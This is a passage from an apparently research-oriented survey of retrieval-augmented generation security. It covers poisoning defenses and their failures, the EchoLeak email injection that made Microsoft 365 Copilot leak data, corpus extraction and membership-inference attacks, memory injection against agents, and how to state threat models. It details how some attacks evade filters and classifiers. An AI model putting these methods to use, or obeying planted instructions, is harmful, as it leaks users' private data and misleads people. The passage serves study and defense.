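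Mohanty and colleagues say that leaving out the question doesn't hurt the attacker, but on NQ it reduced the success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. An attacker who adapts to each system would therefore succeed 79% of the time without TriShieldRAG and 62% of the time with it. By this comparison, the defense has some value on NQ but almost none on HotpotQA, where the rates are 89% without it and 85% with it. Document screening alone might have done better on NQ, since documents that can pass it succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended system.

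The last two layers did not make up for the failure of the first, and on NQ they may have made things worse. The gap between 56% and 62% was fairly stable over four trials, but the layers may not explain all of it, because the undefended system used one model instead of three. On several questions, the two smaller models on the panel outvoted Claude when it had the right answer.

### Why the layers failed together

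The miss rates of stacked checks multiply only if the checks fail independently. If each of three checks misses 10% of planted documents and the misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same documents, 10% get through, the same as with one check.

TriShieldRAG's re-ranking and panel both depend on the same retrieved documents. The five planted passages for a question repeat the same false claim, so they share many words and raise each other's consistency scores. Suppose a planted document has a consistency of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, while a clean one has 0.4 and 0.7. Documents from unknown sources get a provenance rating of 0.5, and known bad ones get 0.1:

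- Planted, marked as a bad source: 0.045 + 0.315 + 0.16 = 0.52
- Clean, unknown source: 0.225 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.505

The planted document ranks higher even with the bad rating. In the experiments, every planted document was labeled as poisoned, which gave clean documents an unrealistic advantage of 0.18. A planted document from an ordinary, unrated source would score 0.70 in this example.

The panel then reads a set of documents in which the planted ones have higher trust scores than the clean ones. If its members disagree, the system removes the least trusted documents, which may now be the clean ones, and the panel votes again on the rest. Each layer follows its rules, but the re-ranking error can cause the system to discard evidence that could have corrected it.

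### The poison share

Mohanty and colleagues originally expected the re-ranking to work as long as planted documents made up less than half of those retrieved. To check this, they varied that share and measured at what share the planted documents' average consistency score overtook that of the clean ones.

| Corpus | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.5 | 0.214 |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 | 0.251 |
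| MS-MARCO | 0.5 | 0.558 |

At k = 5, each planted document makes up 0.2 of the retrieved set. The consistency score therefore starts to favor the attacker at two planted documents on NQ and HotpotQA, and at three on MS-MARCO.

The prediction was wrong because the score counts shared words, not documents. Two planted passages about one claim can share more words than three genuine passages by different writers. MS-MARCO differs because its clean passages also resemble each other, with an average consistency of 0.66, compared with 0.56 on NQ and 0.52 on HotpotQA.

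Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the tipping point from these similarities, but their formula failed on all three corpora, so an operator would have to measure the tipping point. The NQ result was stable across two halves of the questions (0.209 and 0.219), but all the measurements used one retriever and this scoring rule.

At these shares, one part of the trust score starts to favor planted documents, but the defense as a whole has no such sharp limit. The next table shows the results for the adapted attack on NQ. Agreement is the average share of the panel's vote that went to the winning answer, and the last column counts the questions for which the system dropped a clean document before a second vote.

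| Planted documents out of five | ASR | Panel agreement | Clean document dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement was highest when all five documents were planted and the panel was almost always wrong, but it was nearly as high when there was no attack. An operator therefore could not use agreement to tell a clean set of documents from a fully poisoned one. Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as falling when correctness rises, but their figures show that it dips when only some of the documents are planted and the documents conflict.

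The second vote also discarded a clean document for 11 of the 100 questions when there was no attack, because the three models worded the same fact differently and the system counted this as disagreement.

### A shared context or separate answers

TriShieldRAG's panel takes a vote among three models given the same set of documents, while RobustRAG takes a vote among the answers one model gives when it receives each document separately.

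Using models from different companies helps if their mistakes are unrelated and each model is usually right. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three models each answer wrongly with probability p = 0.2 and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single model. If poisoned documents raise p to 0.6, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than a single model. The models' mistakes are also likely to be related when all three read the same false passages. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one model's answer.

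If a model answers from each retrieved document separately, one planted document among ten can change only one of the ten answers, however persuasive it is and whichever model reads it. A panel of models could get the same protection if each member answered this way, but three models and ten documents would require 30 answers per question.

Neither kind of vote works when most of the retrieved documents are planted, as they were in the CamoDocs tests on HotpotQA. Isolation helps only if something else keeps planted documents in the minority, such as a limit on the number of documents retrieved from one source.

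## Limits on who may write and on what retrieved text can cause

An operator can help keep planted documents in the minority by controlling which sources may add documents. The operator can also limit what the system does after reading a document. These controls don't depend on how a document looks, so an attacker cannot get past them just by writing more naturally.

### Checking where a document came from

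When a system adds a document to its corpus, it can record the website or account the document came from, the date and a hash of the text. Some publishers also sign their documents. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone without the private key changes a single character, the check fails.

The system can use these records to refuse a document or to rank it lower. Refusal is stricter, because a planted document with a bad source rating can still outrank a clean one if the system only lowers its rank, as in the TriShieldRAG example.

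| Control | What the system records | What it does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Website, account or signature | Refuses all other documents | A stolen account or a dishonest employee |
| Source ratings | Each source's reputation | Ranks documents from poorly rated sources lower | A site with a good rating that many people can edit |
| Limits per identity | Who contributed each document | Accepts or retrieves only a few from each | Fake identities |
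| Comparison of sources | What each source claims | Flags claims that others contradict | Sources that repeat the same mistake |

Limiting how many retrieved documents can come from one contributor is less effective when extra identities are easy to get. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents and takes at most two from any one contributor. An attacker who wants six of the ten places needs three identities. Getting them takes a few minutes if anyone can open an account with an email address, but it is much harder if each account must belong to a verified employee. Using many fake identities to get around such a limit is called a Sybil attack. The limit also does not stop attacks that need only one document, such as CorruptRAG.

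Ratings have a different weakness, because they apply to a source rather than to each statement it makes. A reliable newspaper's mistaken article gets the same high rating as its accurate ones. If other sites copy the mistake, a system that compares sources will count the copies as confirmation.

### Few defenses act where text enters

The survey by Xu and colleagues classifies each paper by the first stage at which its main method acts. For 42 of the 64 attack papers, that stage is getting material into the corpus, but this is true of only 4 of the 56 defense papers. The 42 attacks include some on images, code examples and the stored memories of AI agents, and one that tampers with the retriever's training.

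Two of the four defenses, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal with where documents come from. The other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a wrong answer back to the documents responsible, so at most the first two could keep planted text out.

The count also leaves out some defenses that use information about sources. Xu and colleagues classify RA-RAG, which weights sources by credibility, as a retrieval defense, and RAGShield, which compares figures across sources, as a defense that acts after retrieval. Many other defenses at those later stages also try to stop planted text, so researchers have responded to the 42 attacks, but most try to limit the damage after the text has entered the corpus.

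### An insider who changes one number

Checking sources doesn't stop someone who has permission to publish. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes an insider who changes one number in a genuine government document and signs the new version with valid credentials. A system that checks only signatures accepts it. An outsider who steals an employee's account could do the same.

Altering a number in a passage barely changes its embedding. When Patil raised a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions of the passage had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 100 pairs of passages from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, the average was 0.9996. It was slightly lower for 174 pairs based on 12 government-style passages, at 0.9989 with one encoder and 0.9979 with another. The size of the change made little difference. With the first encoder, similarity averaged 0.9989 both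 for changes of less than 1% and for changes of more than 100%.

Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a document, so a few changed tokens have little effect:

change in the document's vector ≤ (t / n) × B

Here t is the number of changed tokens, n is the total number, and B is the largest change in any one token's vector. If 2 tokens out of 200 change, the document's vector moves by at most 1% of B. Patil presents this as a proof, but it assumes the other tokens' vectors stay the same. In most modern encoders, each token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the measurements are better evidence than the formula.

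RAGShield reads the numbers directly:

1. Software finds every dollar amount and percentage in a document and works out what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for single filers.
2. It stores each figure in a registry, along with its source.
3. It compares each new figure with those from other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, it blocks the new passage.
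4. It checks the timing. US tax figures normally change on January 1, after an announcement in October or November, so a change in June is suspicious.

On a corpus of 2,742 IRS passages, RAGShield caught all 430 altered figures, while a filter based on embeddings missed 81.6%. However, the test covered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, as 86 of the 199 kinds of figure in the corpus did. The two passages could come from different sections of the same publication, and the IRS had issued all five publications, so an insider there might be able to change every copy of a figure.

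Patil also tried seven ways of disguising a false figure from the software. Three always worked, including writing the number in words, and the other four never did. The overall success rate of 30.9% (43 of 139 attempts) is therefore misleading, because an attacker who had read the paper would choose one of the three that worked. Patil argues that such wording also makes a language model less likely to repeat the figure, but did not test this.

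RAGShield could also raise false alarms. The only test for them used 100 general passages without any government figures, so it had nothing to flag. Real tax guides would be a harder test because they contain worked examples with invented amounts.

Comparing sources works only if most of them are right. When a tax agency raises a deduction, the first document with the new figure is correct but disagrees with all the older ones. RAGShield's calendar is meant to allow for such updates, but an attacker can make a false change at the same time of year.

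### Keeping raw text away from the model that answers

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, assume that the system will retrieve planted text and restrict where that text can go, an approach called information-flow control. In their system, Cordon-MAS, the model that writes the answer never reads the retrieved documents. The work is divided into four roles:

1. The extractor reads the documents and turns each relevant statement into a short record, such as "OpenAI / is led by / Tim Cook / document 3".
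2. The auditor compares the records and rejects suspicious ones.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining records are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer from those records alone.

The records leave out persuasive wording and should leave out any instructions, but a false statement is still false in a record. The auditor therefore gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

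A claim's support is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. Its influence is how much the answer would change without it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65 and accepts those that score 0.45 or less.

Suppose every claim has an influence of 0.9. If one planted document names Tim Cook and four clean ones name Sam Altman, the planted claim has no support and scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. With three planted documents and two clean ones, each planted claim has support from two of the other four claims, so it scores 0.45 and passes. Each clean claim has support from only one of the other four, so it scores 0.675 and the auditor rejects it, even though it is true.

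In the main test, with about 50 questions from each of five collections, Cordon-MAS cut the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%. A larger test on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, was much less favorable:

| SciFact test | No defense | Cordon-MAS, original auditor | Cordon-MAS, improved auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions | 62.0% | 2.0% | – |
| 100 questions | 65.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |

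The improved auditor also uses the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. Yu and colleagues consider the larger test more reliable and attribute the gap to the choice of questions, because the second set retrieved more planted documents that agreed with each other. The number of planted documents in the main test is unclear. The paper describes one per question but also reports that 238 were retrieved on SciFact, nearly five for each of the 50 questions.

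Keeping raw text away from the synthesizer may contribute less protection than the audit does. When Yu and colleagues removed only the auditor, attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average, more often than against the undefended system in the main test. The protection therefore seems to depend mostly on agreement between documents, which an attacker with several documents can fake.

They also tested attackers who knew about the audit. Planted documents that supported one another got past the auditor 70.3% of the time and through the whole set of checks 63.3% of the time. These figures don't show how often the final answer changed. The paper gives adaptive attack success rates of 6% to 10% for Cordon-MAS, but these are scaled from other results rather than measured.

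Cordon-MAS makes three or four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much. With no attack, it answered only 60% of questions, with rates from 40% on HotpotQA to 79% on MS-MARCO. The answers it gave were correct more often than the undefended system's. On SciFact, this more than made up for the refusals, and it answered about 64% of all questions correctly, compared with 46% for the undefended system. On NQ, it answered only about 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 66% for the undefended system.

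Telling an ordinary model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text takes fewer resources, but it only reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24% on SciFact and NQ. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. The evidence for this is shaky, because they also report that the model said "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. Unless some replies did both, at most 18% could have endorsed the claim.

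### EchoLeak

If a system can send data elsewhere, planted text can leak confidential information as well as cause wrong answers. Aim Labs, a security research group, found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could extract confidential information with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, and said that no customers were affected.

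The sender needed very little private knowledge:

| Information | Did the sender need it? |
|---|---|
| The victim's email address | Yes |
| Subjects that employees ask about | Roughly; common workplace topics were enough |
| The exact question | No |
| The company's documents | No |
| The retriever | No; Aim Labs did not know which encoder Copilot used |
| An account at the company | No |

The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot could retrieve it for a wide range of questions. It also contained instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email alongside confidential material, the model could follow them and write a reply that made the user's browser send some of that material to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

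Aim Labs found a way past each of Microsoft's safeguards, although Copilot's design was not public. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email because it was worded like a message to a person. Other safeguards, meant to stop data from leaving through links and images, had gaps.

Restricting who may write is impractical here because companies need to receive email from strangers. Ravia argues that text from outside the organization should not be able to direct the model's use of internal data. The company behind Aim Labs sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in describing the problem as widespread. But Willison (2025) notes that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen other products. He identifies three conditions that make them possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

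Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. For an email assistant, the easiest to remove is usually the route by which data leaves. For example, an operator could prevent replies from loading anything from another site. The operator could also avoid putting outside emails and confidential files in the same prompt, but the assistant could then no longer answer questions that need both.

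Preventing an assistant from sending data out doesn't stop it from giving false answers. It can still give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee may then pay the wrong account.

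## Attackers who can only ask questions

An ordinary user who can't add documents to the corpus can still attack the system by asking questions. Such an attacker normally wants to learn what the corpus contains, because asking a question doesn't usually change the answers other users get.

In an extraction attack, the attacker looks for private text or facts in the system's replies and may start with nothing. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a particular document and wants to find out whether it is in the corpus. To do this, the attacker checks whether the system answers questions about the document better than it could without access to it.

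*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy with details from an identifiable patient's file. Membership alone can also be sensitive. If a corpus holds only the records of patients with one disease, confirming that someone's record is there reveals the diagnosis.

### Extracting the corpus

*LeakDojo* (2026) describes a typical attacker, who can send a limited number of queries, sees only the final replies and doesn't know how the system is built. In most extraction attacks, one part of each query steers the retriever towards a subject, and another tells the generator to repeat whatever the retriever returned. The attacker sends many such queries, often using earlier replies to choose the next subject.

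Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks on four collections: medical consultations, emails from the company Enron, Harry Potter text and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. Their first measure, here called retrieval yield, shows how efficiently the queries reach new documents:

retrieval yield = number of different target documents retrieved / number of documents retrieved, counting repeats

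Suppose an attacker's 200 queries retrieve five documents each, and the 1,000 results include 245 different documents. The yield is 24.5% whatever the size of the corpus, so it doesn't show what share of the corpus the attacker has reached.

A second measure compares each reply with the retrieved text, either by wording or by meaning. A third is the share of retrieved documents that are both on target and reproduced in the reply. The last is the share of queries that retrieve a target document and get an informative answer. Qi and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although in poisoning tests that term refers to how often the system gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

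The table shows the average retrieval yield over the four collections, both with no defense and with a similarity threshold that drops retrieved documents not similar enough to the query.

| Attack | How it chooses what to ask | Yield: no defense / threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A language model writes random sentences | 11.7% / 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Joins random tokens together | 20.3% / 11.2% |
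| Random embedding | Searches for words whose vector is close to that of a random English sentence | 56.9% / 28.7% |
| DGEA | Searches for words whose vector is far from the text already extracted | 60.9% / 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and text that might come before or after an extracted passage | 26.5% / 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks ordinary questions about keywords related to the corpus | 24.5% / 31.3% |

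DGEA has the highest yield against an undefended system, but it depends on knowing the retriever. In a test on the Enron emails, its yield fell sharply when the attacker's encoder differed from the system's. CopyBreak and IKEA did about as well with a different encoder, because they use a language model to write natural sentences. This makes them more realistic choices for an outsider who doesn't know the system's retriever.

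### Why ordinary questions pass the query filter

Qi and colleagues tested the similarity threshold and three other defenses:

- A query filter asks a language model whether each query is trying to extract documents, and rejects those that are.
- A system instruction tells the generator not to reveal raw or private text.
- A summary instruction tells it to summarise the retrieved documents and include only what the answer needs.

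The query filter blocked most queries from every attack except IKEA. The other five all include an explicit command to repeat the retrieved text, which gives away the attacker's intention. IKEA, which Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, introduced, has no such command. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker lists keywords related to the subject of the corpus, such as "migraine" and "insomnia" for a medical assistant.
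2. The attacker picks a keyword and asks a natural question about it.
3. If the reply is informative, the attacker favors that keyword and others close to it in meaning. If not, the attacker uses it less.
4. The attacker continues until the replies become repetitive or the system blocks the questions.

A real patient could ask any one of these questions, so each one passes the filter. The attacker's intention is apparent only from the whole series, and all four defenses check one query at a time. An operator could limit the number of questions per account or look for accounts that ask about an unusually wide range of subjects, although an attacker could divide the questions among several accounts.

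The drawback of IKEA's disguise is that the replies rarely repeat the retrieved text word for word. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions, the similarity in wording between replies and retrieved text was 100% for random tokens and 99% for DGEA, but only 2% for IKEA. The summary instruction cut the first two figures to 4% and 13%. A paraphrase is of little use to someone who wants to copy a novel, but it can still reveal a patient's diagnosis, so whether paraphrasing protects the operator depends on what is private.

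The similarity threshold works best against queries that have little to do with the documents they retrieve. On the English medical collection, queries from DGEA and the random-embedding attack mostly had similarity scores around 0.2, while those from CopyBreak and IKEA were around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore blocked much more retrieval for the first two attacks than for the other two. Thresholds of 0.5 and above reduced the yield of nearly every attack to about zero, but they also blocked documents legitimate users needed.

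IKEA's higher yield with the threshold doesn't mean that the threshold exposed more documents. In the earlier example, suppose the threshold removed 400 of the 1,000 retrieved documents, and the remaining 600 included 188 different ones. The yield would rise to 31.3% (188/600), although the attacker would have reached 57 fewer different documents.

An attacker may also be able to do more than the published attacks show. When Qi and colleagues made each new query differ from the earlier ones, IKEA's yield rose from 24.5% to 35.5% without a defense and from 31.3% to 36.5% with the threshold. Some newer attacks have not been tested against defenses. *ALDEN* (2026), for example, reports better extraction than earlier methods, but on a standard system without filters. It also needs a dedicated graphics processor to generate its queries.

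### Finding out whether a document is in the corpus

Early membership probes were easy to detect because they made unusual requests. One asked the model whether a passage appeared in its context, and another asked it to fill in words removed from the document. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Interrogation Attack, which instead asks natural questions about the document's content.

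They tested the probes against two detectors. One was GPT-4o, given examples of natural and suspicious queries, and the other was Lakera Guard, a commercial tool that looks for injected instructions and jailbreaks. The accuracy figures come from separate tests with no detector running.

| Attack | What it sends | Detection rate: GPT-4o / Lakera Guard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | A question about whether the document is in the context | 100% / 16% | 52% to 81% |
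| S²MIA | Half the document, to see whether the reply resembles the rest | 63% / 7% | 60% to 73% |
| MBA | The document with some words missing | 93% / 97% | 67% to 90% |
| Interrogation Attack | Yes-or-no questions about the content | 1% / 5% | 84% to 96% |

The accuracy ranges cover three collections of scientific and medical documents and four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each collection, the test used 1,000 documents that were in the corpus and 1,000 that were not, so guessing would be right half the time. The system reworded each question and then retrieved three documents.

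For the Interrogation Attack, a language model first writes a short description of the target document, which helps the system retrieve it. The model then writes 30 yes-or-no questions that the document answers. A second model reads the document and supplies the correct answers. The attacker puts the description in front of each question, sends all 30 to the system and calculates a score:

score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

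Here λ sets the penalty for "I don't know", which suggests that the document is missing. If λ is 0.5, a system that gives 26 correct answers and 2 "I don't know" answers scores 0.83, while one that gives 12 correct answers and 10 "I don't know" answers scores 0.23. The attacker sets the dividing line using similar documents known to be outside the corpus. The whole process costs less than two cents per document.

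An accuracy of 84% to 96% is less impressive if few of the documents an attacker checks are in the corpus. Suppose the attack recognises 90% of the documents that are present and wrongly identifies 1% of those that are absent, which is close to its best result. If only one of 1,000 candidate documents is in the corpus, the attacker can expect about ten false alarms for each correct identification. With the model and collection where it performed worst, the attack recognised only 26% of the documents present, at the same false-alarm rate. The attack is better suited to confirming a strong suspicion about one document than to searching through thousands.

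The method also needs a document with enough specific content for 30 questions. One example in the paper asks whether spherical robots have a sealed outer shell, which a model might know without the document. An attacker could then wrongly conclude that the document is in the corpus. Similar documents can cause the same mistake. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from their test corpora, but a company's corpus may contain several versions of one policy. A system could then answer questions about a missing version from another. Tran and colleagues describe a method that tries to correct for some documents being harder to test than others by comparing the system with a reference RAG system.

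Naseh and colleagues argue that preventing the attack would make RAG less useful, because the system would have to answer badly when it has a document or answer well without it. But an operator may be able to detect the series of questions. The attacker writes the description once, so all 30 questions begin with the same words. A simple check for repeated openings could catch them, but both detectors in the tests judged each question separately. An attacker who knew about this check could reword the description each time or use several accounts, so the check would also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

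### When a conversation becomes a document

If the system saves conversations and retrieves them later, users can add to what it retrieves by asking questions. Some AI agents keep records of earlier tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for a new request. A user who can influence those records can plant text without access to the corpus.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack of this kind, called MINJA. In one test, the attacker wants a medical agent to use patient B's data when someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A, adds a false note that redirects the agent to B, and shortens the note over several rounds. The agent repeats the redirection in its own reasoning and saves that reasoning. The final records contain normal questions, so the agent is likely to retrieve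 them when another user asks about A.

The attack requires no special access, but all users must share one memory, and the agent must save the attacker's records. The attacker also has to know which patient, product or term to target. The medical agent started with only four genuine records, and the other two agents (one for web shopping and one for multiple-choice questions) started with none. Each test mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 unrelated questions from other users.

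Under these conditions, MINJA got the agents to produce the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of the victims' questions. The second figure varied from 57% on one set of medical records to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. More genuine records weakened the attack on only one of the three datasets in a further test, which used three targets from each:

| Dataset | 25 genuine questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
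|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (patient records) | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU (medication) | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Webshop (products) | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Even with 100 genuine questions, the attacker contributed at least 13% of the total, a far larger share than in most tests of corpus poisoning.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a medical agent whose memory already contained six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The table gives the attack's success rate.

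| Genuine records at the start | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

This attacker was much weaker than the one in the original tests. It sent two attack questions in the first two rows and four in the others, instead of 15. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one target question, with 50 versions of the false note. It also chose records by edit distance (the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another) rather than by meaning. In the last row, the memory held only about ten records, so the agent probably retrieved all of them.

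The retest suggests that a few correct records about a patient can protect against a small number of false records about the same patient. It gives less support to Sunil and colleagues' expectation that the attack would be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records, because most of those records would be about other patients and would hardly compete for retrieval.

Filtering the records before saving them gave mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any potentially risky question. On the eICU data, it caught 121 of 135 attack questions and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 genuine ones. On MIMIC-III, it caught 123 but wrongly flagged 34 of 50, and on the shopping agent it caught only 53.

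Sunil and colleagues instead gave each record a trust score, based partly on a language model's judgment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records that reached it, including genuine ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 of them poisoned. Every accepted record scored a perfect 1.0, so a stricter threshold could not have separated the poisoned ones from the rest. The scoring also relied partly on the dataset's correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have.

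Giving each user a separate memory stops one customer from planting records for another. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that takes far more than asking questions. Separate memories also prevent the agent from using what it learns from one user's tasks to help other users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in letting agents save and retrieve records freely, which helps them with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

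Separate memories also don't protect against text that the agent reads on a user's behalf. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can save corrupted material from its tools during normal work. Text from a malicious web page could enter the user's private memory this way, without the attacker asking the agent a question.

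## How to state a threat model and report a test against it

A threat model should be precise enough for someone to design a test that could show that the defense fails. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim about a defense without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If developers claim only that their filter resists poisoning, a critic can beat it by planting 50 documents, and the developers can reply that they never claimed it would withstand that many.

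### A specification with eight fields

The table lists what a threat model for a RAG system should state. The last column gives example entries for an invented company that sells internet routers. Its support assistant answers customers using internal repair notes and a public wiki that customers write. The attacker is a stranger who can edit the wiki.

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
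| Goal | The result the attacker wants, and what counts as success | The assistant gives a false phone number to customers who ask how to reach support |
| Private facts known | Question wording, corpus, retriever weights, generator, system prompt | None for certain; the stranger can guess common questions and read the wiki, but not the repair notes |
| Channel | Where the text enters, and what could stop it | Wiki edits; volunteers remove some of them, and the system copies the wiki every night |
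| Document budget | Planted documents per target question, and their length | One edited page, or five with several accounts |
| Pipeline settings | Corpus, chunk size, retriever, k, reranker, generator | 40,000 chunks of 150 words, k = 10, no reranker |
| Knowledge of the defense | The method, its thresholds, its training data | The method and the approximate threshold |
| Queries allowed | How many, and what the attacker learns from each | 50 questions a day; the assistant lists its sources |
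| Cost | Time, money and computing power | One month and $100 |

Xu and colleagues propose a similar reporting card for RAG security studies. Their card also covers the defense's effect on ordinary answers, the delay it adds and the uncertainty of the results.

Most of the tests that the router company needs follow directly from the entries:

- The stranger has to guess the question, so the testers should write the planted text for one set of phrasings and then ask the question in the words of real customers.
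- The wiki is public, so some of the planted documents should be genuine wiki pages with one fact changed.
- The stranger doesn't know the encoder, so the testers should prepare any optimised text on a different one.
- A filter that compares documents may catch five planted pages and miss one, so the company should test both budgets.
- The text enters as a wiki edit, so the testers should add it to a copy of the wiki and let the system cut it into chunks. They can estimate separately how many edits the volunteers would remove.
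- The stranger knows the method, so the planted text should avoid whatever the filter looks for.
- The system copies the wiki once a night, so the stranger can try about 30 versions of a page in a month. A test that allows 500 attempts per page assumes a different attacker.

Under this specification, the company doesn't need to test attacks that use the retriever's weights or attacks by employees who edit the repair notes. It needs a separate specification for a customer who wants to read those notes, because that attacker has a different goal.

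### Why the pipeline settings matter

Papers can easily leave out details of the corpus, but these can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on standard question sets and on expanded versions with more passages that gave the right answer. On the expanded NQ set, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%. CorruptRAG presents its false claim as a correction. Its success rate fell from 88% to 50% in the rewritten version and from 89% to 14% in the template version. The drop to 14% contradicts the paper's claim that the template version kept its high success rate.

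The router company should therefore count how many wiki pages give the correct phone number. A test on a question that dozens of pages answer is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on a question that only one page answers.

Chunk size can have a similar effect. Nie and colleagues found that the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept about 71% of the whole document's similarity to the question at a chunk size of 512, but only 32% at 128. They estimate that a chunk needs about 70% for a reranker to reliably select it, so the same attack could work in a system that uses the larger size and fail in one that uses the smaller.

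### How recent papers describe their attackers

Labels such as "black-box" leave out much of this information. *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls its attacker black-box but not "knowledge-free", because the attacker knows the target questions. The paper also leaves open whether a real system would let the attacker add documents. Yu and colleagues say they adopt the threat model of *Confundo*, but their attacker knows the type of retriever, the preprocessing steps and the family of the generator, none of which the attacker in *Confundo* knows.

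Three other recent papers differ just as much in how they define their attackers. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) sets an exact limit on queries, *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a separate attacker who knows the defense, and *GuardRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker has the retriever's parameters.

| Threat model | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| *Confundo* | The target questions, but nothing about the system | Prepare documents that the system later collects, without asking it any questions |
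| *ToxicRAG* | The target questions, but not the retriever or the generator | Plant one document per question |
| *Logic Hijacking of RAG* | The target question and its correct answer | Ask six questions, plant one document, then ask one more question |
| Yu and colleagues | The type of retriever, preprocessing and family of generator | Typically plant one to five documents when the system retrieves ten |
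| *RAGSentinel* | The target question, family of retriever and subject of the corpus, and that a defense may be running | Plant documents, as long as they make up less than half of those retrieved |
| *GuardRAG* | The target questions and the retriever's parameters | Plant a limited number of documents |

The attacker in *Confundo* comes closest to the stranger with the wiki. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* states the attacker's budget most clearly, but its planted document uses the target question as its title, so a check for copied questions could catch it if titles are included. The stronger attacker in *RAGSentinel* knows the whole algorithm but cannot see which documents the filter removes, which is a good way to separate knowledge of the defense from access to the system. However, *RAGSentinel* limits the attacker to less than half of the retrieval slots, which excludes the original PoisonedRAG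 attack because it often fills all of them.

### What published evaluations leave out

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defenses to see what kind of planted text each used. They read the papers and, where possible, checked the released code and documents.

| Planted text in the test | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| Has another giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length | 5 |
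| Has neither | 2 |
| Unclear from what the researchers published | 6 |

Features other than the question can reveal planted documents just as clearly. In one evaluation, the planted documents had 119 to 162 words and every clean one had 100, so a filter that only counted words would have reached an AUROC of 0.999. In four others, the researchers repeated the false text between 2 and 10 times.

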